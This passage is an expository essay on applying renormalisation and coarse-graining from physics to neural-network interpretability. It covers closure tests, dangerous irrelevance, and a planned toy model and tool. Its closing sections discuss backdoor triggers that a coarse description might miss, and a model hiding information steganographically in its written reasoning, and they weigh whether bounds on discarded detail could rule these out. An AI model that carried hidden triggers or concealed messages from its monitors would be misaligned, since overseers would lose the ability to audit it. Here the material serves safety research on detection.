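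A coarse level can be tested by sorting histories into groups in two ways. The first groups coarse histories that predict the same coarse future. The second groups microscopic histories that predict the same coarse future. If the microscopic histories yield extra groups, then something below the coarse level affects what happens at that level.

For example, a system might have four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, which an observer sees only as A or B. If the chance of moving from A to B is 10% per step from both A1 and A2, knowing which of the two the system is in does not help predict that move. If the chance is instead 1% from A1 and 19% from A2, and the two are equally common, the observer still sees an average of 10%, but knowing which state the system is in would improve the prediction.

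Like an exact causal abstraction, a closed level has zero error. For a nearly closed level, the natural measure is how much information the fine detail adds, which is another average. Suppose the coarse level predicts itself perfectly except on one step in a million, when a microscopic detail settles a 50–50 outcome. The detail adds an average of a millionth of a bit per step, which looks negligible, even though it fully determines the outcome on that one step. Rosas and colleagues apply the framework to models of magnets, random walks on networks and memory in neural systems, but not to trained language models.

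The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* connects this idea to the empirical neural tangent kernel. It distinguishes grouping states that are similar under the kernel from grouping states that lead to the same future behaviour. The second is closer to what Rosas and colleagues do, but the standard algorithm doesn't apply to it, because a process that predicts the future from the past generally isn't reversible. The spectral gap that the post relies on is a useful diagnostic but not a bound. It indicates that the groups are distinct overall, but a single rare detail could still matter.

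### Ways a scheme can fail

If discarding the small components noticeably changes the observable, Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- The scheme orders the components along a direction that is not the network's own hierarchy.
- The direction is right, but the cutoff is at the wrong level of detail.
- The measure of relevance doesn't match what the computation needs. (Fisher information alone, for example, was a poor guide to which weights to prune.)
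- A feature is dangerously irrelevant. It shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes the large-scale result.

Landau's theory of magnets gives a standard example of dangerous irrelevance. Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation m takes the value that minimises tm² + um⁴, where t is negative and u is a positive coupling, so m = √(−t/2u). In more than four dimensions, u is an irrelevant coupling, meaning that it shrinks with each step of coarse-graining, but it still cannot be dropped. With t = −1, the magnetisation is about 7 at u = 0.01 and about 71 at u = 0.0001. It has no finite value at u = 0, because only the um⁴ term stops it from growing without limit. A coupling like this can be irrelevant near one fixed point and relevant near another. A network could have an equivalent, such as a weak feature that limits a strong one.

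In all four failures, the coarse description gets the observable wrong. Moving the cutoff might separate the second from the others, but Greenspan and colleagues offer no general way to tell the four apart. They accept that some cases may reveal regimes where worst-case guarantees are impossible.

### A toy model and a general tool

The agenda has two planned products, and Greenspan and colleagues hope to move from theory to tool as earlier work on superposition did. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed how superposition works by building toy networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. Within about a year, this work had led to sparse autoencoders for real language models.

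The first product is a toy model of renormalisation. It would be a small, well-understood setting for studying how features combine and depend on scale. The networks would probably be trained on data with a known hierarchy, such as Brill and Carlson's percolation data. The most ambitious goal is to prove that fine components have only a bounded influence on behaviour that matters for safety.

The second is a general renormalisation tool for real models, which would extract features at an adjustable scale. It might coarse-grain a graph of activations as physicists coarse-grain a lattice, or group states by the futures they predict. Ideally it would be better than sparse autoencoders at finding the right features and at reflecting the network's real computation. Greenspan and colleagues expect to reach this goal gradually, starting with renormalisation-like behaviour in existing tools.

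The precedent is encouraging, but it also shows a risk. The toy networks assumed that features are directions, and sparse autoencoders inherited that assumption and its problems. A renormalisation tool would similarly inherit whatever hierarchy its designers put into the toy data.

Greenspan and colleagues expect a rich analogy between networks and physics, but do not claim that networks are strictly renormalisable. They think rigorous separation of scales will appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also concede that the guarantees may weaken in real systems, and that the tool may require too much computation for the largest models.

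### Objections and replies

Networks have no built-in notion of distance, so nobody can say in advance which details are "short-range". Greenspan and colleagues agree, and treat the right scale as something to discover. They suggest several kinds of closeness, such as neighbouring tokens, links in a graph of text or similarity under a kernel, and would favour measures that follow power laws, as quantities in physics do near critical points. They add that in physics, many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. Trained networks have not yet shown the same robustness. In Chen and colleagues' grokking experiment, which directions counted as relevant depended on a choice of units.

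In 2025, Greenspan and colleagues set out an earlier roadmap for the programme, and a sceptical reader objected that attention mixes information from every distance at once. The group replied that a theory of attention would be non-local in the input, but that long-range links only change the kind of renormalisation required. This is partly convincing. Physicists do renormalise magnets with long-range interactions, but those interactions usually weaken with distance in a regular way. Suppose we add one direct link of strength 1 between two spins 1,024 places apart in the chain at K = 1. After ten decimations that keep both spins, every ordinary coupling has practically vanished, but the extra link still has strength 1. The coarse description has to list that link individually. An attention head creates such links depending on the text, so the list would change with every prompt.

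The same reader argued that renormalisation is little help in working backwards, because many different microscopic systems can produce the same coarse laws. The programme's authors replied that they don't aim to reverse the flow, and that condensed-matter physicists also have many valid schemes to choose from. This is a good answer for predicting an observable, since any scheme within the error budget will do, but it is weaker for auditing, because two models could share the same coarse description even if one of them had a hidden trigger. Another reader asked what hidden messages might be missed if a network had six stable coarse-grainings and researchers checked only one. The programme's authors doubted that anyone could list every coarse-graining, but agreed that using several would help.

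Greenspan and colleagues recognise that harmful behaviour could sit in the discarded part. One of their examples is steganography, in which a model hides information in apparently random tokens of its written reasoning. They answer that the guarantee covers such behaviour, because if the discarded part can't change the observable by more than ε, nothing hidden in it can either. In the localisation proposal, Vaintrob adds that the smallest interactions are too simple to carry out deception.

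But a trigger can be much simpler than the behaviour it sets off. Recognising one unusual phrase takes little computation, and the long plan that follows could use ordinary coarse features that every description keeps. A bound would rule this out only if it covered the trigger's effect on those features and the observable measured the resulting behaviour. Researchers would therefore need a measurable definition of the harm before they could prove that the fine detail can't cause it. The 2025 roadmap left open whether a concept as abstract as deception corresponds to anything in a network's variables.
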